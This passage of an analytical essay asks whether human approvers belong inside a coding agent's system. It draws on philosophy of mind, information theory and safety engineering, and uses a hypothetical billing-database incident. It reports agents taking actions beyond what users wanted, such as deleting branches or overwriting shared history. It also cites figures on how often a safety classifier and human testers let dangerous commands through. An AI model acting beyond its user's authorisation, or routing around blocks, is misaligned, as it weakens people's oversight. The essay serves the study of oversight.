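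But some differences matter. A device that could not store information and retrieve it in the right context would not be a memory, wherever it was. Wheeler concludes that we need an independent standard for which differences count, and he wants a scientific theory of cognition to supply it. Andy Clark relies instead on our everyday sense of what belongs to thinking.

An analyst of the billing system can base a more modest standard on the task. If the job is to decide whether each proposed command may run, the operator and the classifier both do it, though one makes more mistakes. An unreliable memory chip is still part of a computer, and its faults are the computer's faults. By this standard, the gap between 6.3 and 2.4 percent is no reason to exclude the operator from the system.

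Because of the gap, swapping the approver does produce a system with a different safety record. If the billing company tests its agent with the classifier and then goes back to human approval, it can't keep quoting those results.

The two approvers also differ in what they handle and what they can find out. Under the earlier article's design, changes to files inside the project go ahead without reaching the classifier because users can review and reverse them later. An operator can also get information the classifier never receives, for example by asking the tax team whether it needs fractions of a cent. When the decision on a command depends on such information, a machine that sees only the developer's request and the command isn't doing the same job, and the comparison fails until someone gives it that information.

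### Filtering commands and giving permission

Clicking "approve" can create permission as well as filter out dangerous commands. Suppose the operator owns the billing database and has the right to decide what happens to it. Nobody has permission to round the invoices until the operator clicks "approve", and the click grants it even if the decision is a bad one. Galaxy Zoo has nothing comparable, because a volunteer who labels a galaxy as a spiral does not make it one.

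Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, only checks whether the user has already given permission. Its instructions treat any action the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that the company examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for review) as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. An operator with the right to decide can make a foolish choice but cannot make this mistake,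 because the operator's own approval is the consent.

Some permissions stay entirely with people. The classifier's standard rules never allow the agent to send code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants this done has to switch modes or run the command personally. The August change therefore had the classifier filter commands, but users kept the authority to permit them, which they exercise mainly through what they ask the agent to do.

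A company could declare that any command the classifier passes is permitted, but the permission would then come from the managers who adopted that rule, and the classifier would be applying it. The substitution test therefore works well for filtering, where a machine can do the same job, and badly for authorising, where the nearest machine equivalent depends on a person who gave permission in advance.

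Whether the billing operator is filtering actions or authorising them depends on the company's rules and can't be determined from the screen. A junior employee told to stop anything that looks destructive is only filtering. If the same prompt goes to the head of the tax team, the same click may authorise a change to the accounts. The analyst should find out what an approval means in that company before applying the test, and record the two jobs separately if one person does both.

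### Is a connection enough?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to the whole line of argument. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which someone asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and is told that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which means inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

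In their view, whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on the nature of the thing itself. They propose that cognition requires non-derived content, which is meaning that does not come from social convention. A white flag means surrender only because people have agreed that it does, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, explains that they consider it logically possible for thinking to extend beyond the brain but hold that this does not actually happen.

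This requirement is hard for Otto's notebook to meet, since the notebook contains only conventional writing, but it doesn't exclude the operator. A person who reads a prompt has thoughts with the kind of content that Adams and Aizawa require. Smart makes the same point in a footnote and suggests that human-extended systems may meet the requirement even if machines alone do not.

The nerve and the muscle are still a problem for the test. Showing that a component can think doesn't show whose process it belongs to. The operator is certainly thinking, but that thinking might be entirely the operator's own, with the prompt and the click only connecting it to the agent.

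Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that a single brain cell cannot think either, yet nobody concludes that it plays no part in an animal's thinking. Coupling is supposed to make a pencil or a notebook part of a larger system that thinks, not a thinker in its own right, and only some kinds of coupling do this. Otto, for example, rarely acts without consulting his notebook where it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds.

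An operator who approves commands meets these standards fairly well. The program cannot run a protected command without the operator's answer, and it acts on that answer without checking it. Access is less reliable, since the operator may be away. A colleague whom the developer consults once about tax rules meets the standards much less well, because the work does not regularly depend on that person and the developer may well question the advice.

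Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher take a middle position in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they also hold that tight coupling isn't enough, because the system as a whole has to take responsibility for the meaning of what it does. If a tired operator clicks through a prompt without reading it, the case would be doubtful, because neither the program nor the operator is taking responsibility for whether the command matches the request.

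Critics also worry that the test lets in too much, a problem known as cognitive bloat. *Superdupersizing the Mind*, among other works, describes it as a persistent difficulty for the extended mind. Suppose the billing agent looks up the correct form of a command in a public online manual. If the manual had been in the product's own files, it would have counted as part of the product, so by parity the website seems to count too, and perhaps so do the volunteers who wrote it.

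The conditions on coupling exclude some of these cases. A manual that the agent consults once fails the requirement of regular use. The volunteers fail because Clark and Chalmers count only things that play an active part at the time, not those "dangling at the other end of a long causal chain". But a manual that the agent opens in every session and follows without question would probably qualify. Clark and Chalmers accept that some intermediate cases have no definite answer. For the billing company, the written question again sets the practical limit, since the manual belongs in an explanation of Tuesday's damage only if the agent took the rounding command from it.

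### Who brings whom into the loop

Smart's third condition concerns whose process it is. His main example is a system by Branson and colleagues that identifies a bird's species from a photograph. The software analyses the picture first and, if it is confident enough, answers without involving anyone. Otherwise it asks people simple questions, such as whether the bird has a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. Most people find these easy, although few could name the species. The software calculates which question would most narrow down the candidates, combines the reply with its own analysis and then chooses the next question.

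Smart uses the term "active engagement" when software determines during a task whether it needs people, what to ask them and when. He therefore assigns most of the credit or blame for the result to the software, and treats the people as an extension of its abilities.

In the billing company, the third condition separates the developer from the approving operator. Suppose the developer starts the agent, watches each step, rewrites the instructions when the work goes wrong and decides when to stop. The developer is then running the loop and does not meet the condition. On Smart's account, the agent is more naturally called an extension of the developer's thinking than the reverse. The operator may be doing something else until a prompt arrives. The program determines when to present the command, waits for the click and carries on, so that operator meets the condition.

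Many people who use coding agents are in both positions. They set the task and direct the work, and they also answer the program's prompts. The result of applying the condition therefore differs between the two roles. An analyst who looks only at the person's job title will miss this difference.

An ordinary permission prompt is a weaker case than the bird system. If an engineer has written a rule that every database command needs approval, the program follows that rule however the task is going. Claude Code's newer arrangement took most approvals away from users, but those that remain fit Smart's third condition better than before because they depend on what has happened during the task. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.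 Where the agent runs without a screen on which to ask anyone, the program stops at that point, and there is no operator who could count as part of the system.

Smart himself says this condition is perhaps the most problematic of the three. The program that summons the billing operator belongs to a company that hired the operator, set the rule and can switch the agent off, and under some theories of control those powers would matter more than the timing of a prompt. The analyst's purpose is also broader than the condition's, which is only to show whether a person is part of the machine's thinking. A developer who fails the condition is therefore not automatically part of the environment. The developer and the agent may still form a joint cognitive system with the developer in charge, and an investigator who wants to know why the agent proposed to round the invoices will probably have to start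 with what the developer asked it to do.

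## The information-flow test: does the person's decision make a difference?

A program can stop and wait for an operator who always gives the same answer. Under the information-flow criterion, the pause alone does not make that operator part of the system, because leaving them out loses no information about what happens next. When an operator's answers vary, Shannon's information theory can be used to measure how much information is lost by leaving them out.

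### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is to someone who has not yet seen it. If an operator refuses with probability p, the entropy of the decision is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. If an operator refuses half the time, the entropy of their decisions is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If they refuse a tenth of the time, it is 0.47 bits. If they never refuse, it is zero, because anyone could predict the decision.

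Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose half of all commands are dangerous, and an operator refuses exactly the dangerous ones. Someone who cannot see the commands starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a command is dangerous. Seeing the operator's click removes all of that uncertainty, so the click carries 1 bit of information about danger. If the operator refused safe and dangerous commands at the same rate, the click would carry no information about danger.

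### Discrimination and leftover influence

Discrimination, I(danger; decision), measures how well the operator's decisions separate dangerous commands from safe ones. Leftover influence, I(next state; decision | machine state), measures how much the decision helps an analyst predict the next state when they already know the machine's current state, including the proposed command and the program's rules. When leftover influence is close to zero, the analyst can predict the machine's behaviour almost as well without knowing the person's decision.

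Leftover influence matches the information-flow criterion more closely. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses a quantity of the same form to look for the boundaries of living things such as cells and ant colonies, with the whole environment in place of one person's decision. A high value suggests that the analyst has chosen the wrong unit, because explaining the unit's behavior requires so much information from outside it.

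The two measures can give opposite results. In the invented cases below, half of the commands are dangerous, and the next state records only whether the command runs.

| Operator | Discrimination | Leftover influence |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 1 bit |
| Refuses exactly the dangerous commands, using a written rule that anyone could apply to the command's text | 1 bit | 0 |
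| Refuses exactly the dangerous commands, using knowledge that the machine's state does not reflect | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The reviewer who tosses a coin adds no safety, but explaining which commands ran requires knowing the tosses. The reviewer who follows a fixed rule stops every dangerous command, even though an analyst who knows the rule can predict each refusal. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a system can be informationally closed and still depend causally on its environment, as long as the outside influence can be predicted from the system's own state. Finding that a person's decisions add no information beyond that state therefore doesn't prove that the person has no effect.

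Moving a person inside the boundary makes their click internal, but the enlarged system then depends on whatever influences that person. Krakauer and colleagues show that the system becomes more closed only if the dependence it makes internal is larger than the outside dependence it adds. Suppose the billing operator forwards every prompt to the tax team and copies the reply. Including the operator doesn't make the system more closed, because the tax team's replies are as hard to predict as the clicks were. An operator who relies on long experience of the accounts adds much less outside dependence.

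Leftover influence can easily be mistaken for the amount of information the person sends to the machine. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) show the mistake in *Information Flows?* with an example that also applies to billing. Suppose the agent randomly proposes either to round the invoices or to leave them alone, and the operator randomly confirms or reverses the proposal. Neither the proposal nor the operator's answer predicts the result alone, but together they determine it. An analyst who already knows the proposal will credit the whole bit to the operator, while one who already knows the operator's answer will credit it to the agent.

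James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither the operator nor the agent alone. An analyst drawing a boundary therefore has a reason to include both, but cannot say that the operator contributed 1 bit and the agent none. In this example, a log of clicks and results is not enough, because without the proposals the analyst would find no relationship between the operator's answers and what happened to the invoices.

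### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

The best available figures on how well people distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones come from a controlled experiment that Anthropic published when it made automated approval the default in its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

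The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed level.

Calculating discrimination also requires the rate at which people refuse safe commands, which Anthropic does not report for the testers. Outside the experiment, users of the coding agent rejected 3 percent of command prompts. If we treat all of those rejections as false alarms and assume that half of the commands are dangerous, the overall refusal rate is 8.3 percent, the midpoint of 13.6 and 3. At that rate, the decision has an entropy of 0.413 bits. Knowing whether each command is dangerous reduces the average uncertainty about the decision to 0.384 bits. The discrimination is the difference, about 0.03 bits.

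| Approver | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Discrimination per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 0.72 bits |
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.03 bits |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | 0.04 bits |
| Testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% (assumed) | 0.002 bits |

The classifier's false-alarm rate comes from an earlier version, which Anthropic ran on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. Using that version's 17 percent miss rate as well would lower the classifier's score to 0.63 bits, still more than twenty times the testers' score. The testers' low score does not depend much on the assumption that they refused 3 percent of safe commands. If they had refused none, they would have scored only 0.07 bits.

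By the end of a long session, a refusal is almost no evidence that the command is dangerous, because people refuse dangerous commands hardly more often than safe ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may simply have been faster clickers. But the decline fits an argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but one who receives five hundred is likely to approve a malicious action buried among routine ones. On this view, the company partly determines how much its operators contribute by deciding how many prompts to send them.

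The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, and both blocked 137. Keeping the testers as a further check on the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, so their refusals would have added very little protection.

But the experiment gave people few chances to use knowledge that a machine lacks. The commands were clearly dangerous from their text, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they did not need project knowledge, such as the fact that a tax calculation needs fractions of a cent. The results are therefore strong evidence about people who screen for obvious danger, but weak evidence about an operator who knows the billing system well.

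### Why one person can count for plans and hardly for commands

A decision can't add more information than its own entropy, so an analyst can calculate an upper limit on leftover influence from the refusal rate alone. At the 3 percent refusal rate for commands, the limit is about 0.19 bits per decision.

Users of the same product treat plans very differently from single commands, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. A decision about a plan can therefore carry at most about 0.96 bits of information, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. For either kind of decision, the influence that remains once the proposal is known could be much lower, for example if people rejected only plans of an easily recognisable type. Still, a person who reviews both plans and commands may matter a great deal in explaining why the agent took a certain approach,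 but hardly at all in explaining why one command partway through went ahead. To explain Tuesday's damage, the investigator should find out whether anyone approved a plan that mentioned rounding.

These limits vary with the product and the period. Anthropic's earlier article reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, which would raise the limit for commands to 0.37 bits. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, where the user makes no decision to measure. The billing company should calculate the figure from its own log.

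An operator also cannot tell safe commands from dangerous ones if the prompt leaves out information about the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits any code hidden in the script, so an operator may read every word of the command and still approve it.

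*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. A company could do this easily from its logs, but a decline could mean either that the operators have stopped reading the commands or that the agent has stopped proposing bad ones. Occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking command that cannot run, as the vendor did, would help distinguish the two.

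### What the averages leave out

The calculation combines the 13.6 percent rate from paid testers, who had no data of their own at risk, with the 3 percent rate from users doing real work. People may be more careful with their own databases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Assuming equal odds also makes the scores larger than they would be in ordinary use. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would provide about 0.011 bits per decision, and someone with the testers' refusal rates about 0.00015. Two operators' scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same odds.

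People can also disagree about which actions are dangerous. The reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. An operator's low score may therefore partly reflect disagreement with the labels.

The test's most serious limit is that it can understate the importance of rare vetoes, because entropy depends on how often something happens, not how much it matters. An operator who refuses one command in 1,000 can have a leftover influence of at most 0.011 bits per decision, yet that one refusal might save every invoice the company has. A safety analysis should therefore also estimate the damage that refusals prevent.

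Averages are also a poor guide to a single event. If an operator approves 97 percent of prompts, one more approval carries little information, even though the command in question would not have run without it. To find out what would have happened if the operator had decided differently, the company has to intervene and change the decision.

### Changing the part and watching the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver developed a test of this kind, called mutual manipulability, from the way neuroscientists identify the parts of a mechanism. Something is part of a mechanism if both changing it changes what the whole does and changing what the whole does changes it. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) applies this test to the dispute over where thinking ends.

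Kaplan illustrates the test with experiments on touch in monkeys. Researchers vibrated a monkey's skin and found brain cells that fired in time with the vibration, so engaging the whole activity (sensing touch) changed the part (the cells). Decades later, another team trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with direct electrical stimulation of those cells. The monkeys did the task as well as before, so changing the part could drive the whole.

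Kaplan classes gravity as a background condition because it passes only half of the test. People reach for objects less accurately when researchers alter the gravitational force on them, but reaching doesn't alter gravity. The same reasoning excludes the electricity supplier, whereas the idea of a "functional relationship" could not. Cutting the power stops the coding agent, but starting a billing repair has no noticeable effect on the power station. Kaplan argues that the strength of a connection can't separate parts from background, since a toaster depends heavily on a generator that is not part of it.

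*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) restates the test as a set of matched experiments on a process with a beginning and an end. Its example is a small worm that crawls backwards when something touches its head. To show that a certain nerve cell is part of this response, researchers touch the head and check that the cell fires. They also touch the head with the cell disabled to see whether the worm still reverses, and stimulate the cell without touching the head to see whether the worm reverses anyway.

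The billing company could run a similar experiment on a copy of its database, with its own operators working an ordinary shift. The process begins with a repair request and ends with the final state of the invoices table. The company would mix three kinds of trial at random:

- **Start the process and watch the operator.** Some requests lead the agent to propose a harmful command and others do not. Researchers record whether operators read longer, check the database or refuse more often when the command is harmful.
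- **Override the operator's judgement.** The agent receives the same requests, but the program ignores the operator's answers and approves everything. Researchers check whether the invoices end up different from those in trials where the answers count.
- **Insert a refusal.** The program refuses a command that the operator approved. Researchers check whether the final table changes or the agent reaches the same result with another command.

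In the override trials, the program has to replace the operator's answer with an approval every time, to test whether the operator's judgement matters. Simply removing the operator would leave the program waiting indefinitely, which would show only that it needs a click. If an operator approves everything, the override would change nothing.

The inserted refusals also have to resemble real ones. Craver and colleagues add this condition because an artificial change can have effects that the part normally never has. For example, overstimulating the worm's nerve cell can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot. Refusing half of all commands would certainly affect the invoices, but would reveal little about an operator who refuses 3 percent. At that rate, 1,000 prompts yield only about 30 refusals, so the trial would have to be long. Adding more harmful commands would shorten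 it, but might make the operators more alert than usual.

### Can anyone change the whole without changing the part?

The main objection concerns the second half of the original test. To find out whether one thing affects another, an experimenter should change the first without affecting the second by some other route. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that nobody can do this with a whole and its parts, because any change to the whole also changes some of its parts. If the operator's decision is part of the repair process, the company can't change the process first and then see whether the decision changes.

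The matched experiments avoid this problem because researchers change only the start of the process and observe the operator partway through. Baumgartner and Casini accept that the new version no longer needs an impossible intervention, but they argue that it gives up too much. Researchers use it to find causes between the start and end of a process, so being part of a system becomes a matter of ordinary cause and effect. They also object that it provides no way to show that anything lies outside the system.

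The first of these drawbacks matters more to philosophers than to the billing company, which mainly wants to know whether its operator's judgement affects the invoices. The test's inability to exclude anything is a practical problem. Kaplan says that passing the test is sufficient for being part of the mechanism but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that something is outside. Yet he classes gravity as background because it fails. Craver and colleagues give examples of parts that the test misses. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect because the other takes over. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle is part of what makes the bicycle move, but pedalling does not change it.

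Both cases also occur at the billing company. If a classifier checks the same commands as the operator, overriding the operator may change nothing because the classifier catches the same mistakes. The engineer's rule about which commands need approval is like the bracket because every repair depends on it but none changes it. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that someone is part of the process, though someone who fails it may still be part of it.

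Baumgartner and Casini also show that if the experiments take place under different conditions, a part can pass all of them without ever carrying an effect from beginning to end. For example, operators might respond to harmful commands only on quiet days, while refusals affect the program only on busy ones. The company can reduce this risk by running all three kinds of trial under the same conditions.

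Krickel (2020), in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, raises the opposite worry, that the test includes too much. Krickel's example is leg movements, which pass when a person has to remember the way out of a maze, although few people would call walking part of memory. The office chat service that delivers the billing prompts would also pass, because blocking its messages or inserting a false refusal changes the outcome, and starting a repair sends messages through it. Leftover influence does not distinguish the service from the operator either, because the message copies the decision, so anyone who knows one learns nothing more from the other. To tell them apart, the analyst has to go back to the trace, which shows that the operator made the decision and the chat service only passed it on.

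## The control test: who directs, stops or changes whom?

The control criterion draws the system's boundary by who can choose to direct, stop or change whom. At the billing company, blocking the office chat service or overriding the operator can change what happens to the invoices, but of the two, only the operator can choose to stop a command. The operator can refuse the agent's commands and the managers can reassign the operator, while the agent can do neither. The boundary therefore depends again on whether the analyst starts from the agent or from the company.

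### Two rules that put the operator outside the agent

C. West Churchman, a philosopher and pioneer of systems research, suggested deciding whether something belongs to a system by asking whether it matters to the system's objectives and whether the decision-maker can do anything about it. Anything that matters but that the decision-maker cannot control is part of the environment. BPMInstitute's *The Systems Viewpoint* summarises Churchman's environment as "the fixed constraints". Hollnagel and Woods's rule for joint cognitive systems has much the same form. If the agent is the decision-maker, an operator who is free to refuse is one of its fixed constraints.

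Werner Ulrich later turned Churchman's ideas into a checklist, which appears in i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022). An analyst uses it to ask who the decision-maker is and which conditions of success that person controls, then who the decision-maker ought to be and which conditions that person ought to control. The "ought" questions are useful at the billing company, where the number of prompts per hour matters a great deal to the operator, who has no say in it. That number is therefore currently part of the operator's environment. An analyst may conclude that the operator ought to control it, but that is a recommendation and should not appear in a description of how Tuesday's system worked.

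Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. Even a robot's motors and joints usually count as environment, because the agent can choose what signal to send them but not how the arm will move. The calculation of the reward is also outside the agent, even when it takes place inside the robot's body, because it defines the agent's task.

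Under this rule, the approving operator is one of the things that determine how the environment responds. Suppose the agent is in situation *s* and proposes command *c*, and the operator approves with probability q(s, c). Then

P(next state | s, c) = q(s, c) × P(next state | s, c runs) + (1 − q(s, c)) × P(next state | s, c refused)

The agent chooses *c*, but the operator determines *q*. A clearer description of the command may make approval more likely, but the rule requires absolute control, not just influence. The agent's ability to predict the operator doesn't matter either, because the boundary marks only the limit of the agent's control.

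If the operator approves everything, q is always 1 and a proposal has the same effect as an action. That operator adds nothing by the information-flow criterion, but is still outside the agent by Sutton and Barto's rule, because the agent cannot prevent a refusal next time. The first criterion measures how much a person's decisions vary, and the second measures whether anyone else can dictate them.

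For Sutton and Barto, the boundary depends on the task. In a complicated robot, one learning agent's high-level decisions may be part of the situation a lower-level agent faces. Gupta (2024) adds in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings. If the billing company gave its agent a private copy of the database that it could rebuild at any time, that copy would be much closer to being part of the agent, but the real invoices table would stay outside.

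These rules suit an engineer who is training an agent and needs to know what it can choose. They are less useful to an investigator, because they put the operator in the same category as a full disk. Both can prevent a command from taking effect, but only the operator is there to control what the agent does.

### The safety control loop

Systems-safety analysis includes both the operator and the agent but treats them as separate. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact, so a system can be unsafe even if every component works. Leveson and John Thomas used this idea to build a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*.

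An analyst using STPA draws a loop in which a controller takes control actions that constrain a controlled process, and the process returns feedback. The controller may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, and it has a model of the process it controls, called the process model. A controlled process may itself control something else, so the loops form a hierarchy with the highest authority at the top. For the billing company, the hierarchy could look like this.

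| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering managers | The operator's work and the approval rules | Setting rules, limiting prompts, switching off the agent | Incident reports and logs |
| Developer | The agent's task | Making requests, correcting the agent, ending the session | The agent's messages and the finished code |
| Approving operator | The agent's protected commands | Approving or refusing | The text of the prompt |
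| Coding agent | The files and the database | Running commands and editing code | Command output and test results |

The operator is outside the controlled process, which in that row is the agent, but inside the system that the analysis covers. This result is consistent with Sutton and Barto's, because an operator can be outside the agent and still be part of the arrangement that keeps the agent's work safe. Rismani and colleagues use the OECD's machine-based definition of an AI system and also include people in their control diagrams.

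In STPA, the outer edge of the diagram also depends on control: it encloses the parts over which designers, developers, engineers or automated agents have some control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the house next door. The billing company can retrain its operator and rewrite its approval rules, so both are inside its diagram. The model's training is outside because the company cannot change how the vendor did it, although the vendor's own safety staff would have to include it in their diagram.

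The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. STPA describes each one by its source, the action, the context, the resulting hazard, and whether the danger lies in taking, omitting or mistiming the action. Tuesday's entry might read, "The operator approves the rounding command while the tax calculations still need fractions of a cent, leaving the company with inaccurate invoices." Another could cover a refusal that comes too late. For each entry, the analyst asks how the action could happen, for example because feedback is missing or the controller's process model is wrong, and writes a safety requirement to prevent it. An investigator who concludes with "operator error" has therefore stopped at the start of the analysis, before working out a remedy.

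Two cases that Rismani and colleagues studied show how much a person's place in the control loop can vary. In the Netherlands, researchers are designing a model that warns clinicians when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinician makes the final decision, so the warning is best drawn as feedback to the person in control. In Canada, researchers are developing a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. Nobody approves each dose, so the program is the immediate controller. The coding agent lies between the two because it selects the action but must wait for permission.

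One objection is that a diagram of boxes and arrows treats people like machine parts. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, blame this habit for much of what is wrong with their field. They argue that systems work largely because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. They cite anaesthetic teams who set up a patient monitor in their own elaborate way before each heart operation because the standard setup did not show what they needed. A billing operator may likewise open the database to count the affected rows before approving anything. A diagram based on the company's written procedure would omit that check, and a manager relying on the diagram might remove the operator's database access without realising what it was for. The analyst can avoid this by basing the diagram on observed work.

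### What a controller needs

A person drawn as a controller in a diagram may be unable to control anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose goals do not conflict. A person answering permission prompts therefore needs authority, timely feedback, an adequate model of the process and an action that works.

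An operator has authority if their refusals stand. If a manager routinely reverses them to keep the work moving, the operator has very little authority, even though they can press a button to refuse. An operator whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may have authority, but they also have a conflicting goal.

Feedback has to arrive while it can still affect the decision. In introducing the Joint Control Framework, Lundberg and Johansson (2021) mark the points on a control loop where the operator can perceive the process, decide and act. The process may have its own momentum, so the analyst has to place all three points in time. If the number of altered invoices appears only after the click, the operator perceives the problem too late for a refusal to help.

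The operator's model of the process has to include anything that could cause the damage. Hollnagel and Dekker recall the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that pilots had never heard of pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added the software so that the new aircraft would handle like earlier 737s, and had insisted that pilots switching from those needed no extra training. The crews were in command, but their model of the aircraft lacked the most important part, this software. An operator who doesn't know that the tax calculations read the invoices table is in a similar position.

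Finally, the operator's action must have the intended effect. A refusal works only if the program waits for the operator's answer before running the command. Ending the session is a poor substitute if the command has already run.

An operator who lacks one of these is a controller on paper only. A safety analyst should still show that person as part of the system and mark the missing feedback or ineffective button on the diagram. Moving the operator into the environment would make the diagram look simpler, but it would hide the weak control that the company needs to find out about.

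Chin and colleagues also point out that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. The operator may have no effective control over individual commands while the managers can still switch off the agent. They argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. On Tuesday the company failed at one of its goals, keeping its invoices accurate, but the agent had not taken charge of anything.

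### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a more demanding standard in their 2018 account of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Its tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person, involved in the system's design or use, who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

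We can check tracking by asking what would have happened if the reasons had been different. The company had a good reason to keep fractions of a cent, because the tax team needed them. Without that need, rounding the invoices might have been harmless. A system that tracked this reason would have rounded them only if the tax team did not need the fractions. If the operator approved Tuesday's command without reading it, the system would have rounded in either case, so it failed the condition even though a person was in the loop. A classifier with a rule protecting the tax data could have met it. Tracking concerns the behaviour of the whole arrangement, and a permission prompt is only one way to achieve it.

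The tracing condition requires a person, but not necessarily the operator. The account name in the log does not show what the operator understood. The engineer who wrote the approval rule may know what the agent can do to a database without knowing how the company calculates tax. The tax team has the reverse problem. Quite possibly, nobody at the company met the condition on Tuesday, even though every command had a named approver.

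The conditions measure the quality of control but do not settle who is part of the system. They do require an analyst to look beyond the person who most directly operates it. Their weak point is the word "relevant". If the developer wants rounded amounts and the tax team wants fractions, the system cannot respond to both, so the company has to decide whose reasons prevail before anyone can say whether the system tracked them.

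### Why supervisors lose the ability to intervene

A person may meet all these requirements on the first day of a job and gradually stop meeting them because the automation works well. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how this happens in process plants and on flight decks. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

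Taking over a process requires skills that people do not practise while supervising it. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. Skills decline without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have only a novice's skill when something goes wrong and they must take over. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor replacement because people learn this by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Similarly, an engineer who no longer writes database commands could become worse at recognising a bad one.

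Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once, without that preparation, can use only minimal information. A permission prompt that interrupts a person doing other work creates the same difficulty.

Bainbridge also cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The half-hour limit applies less directly to permission prompts, because the program pauses and prompts the user, whereas a plant operator has to notice the problem unaided. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers seems to reflect habit more than lapsed vigilance.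 But people can also click to approve an action without noticing what it is, just as operators can with the numbers they log.

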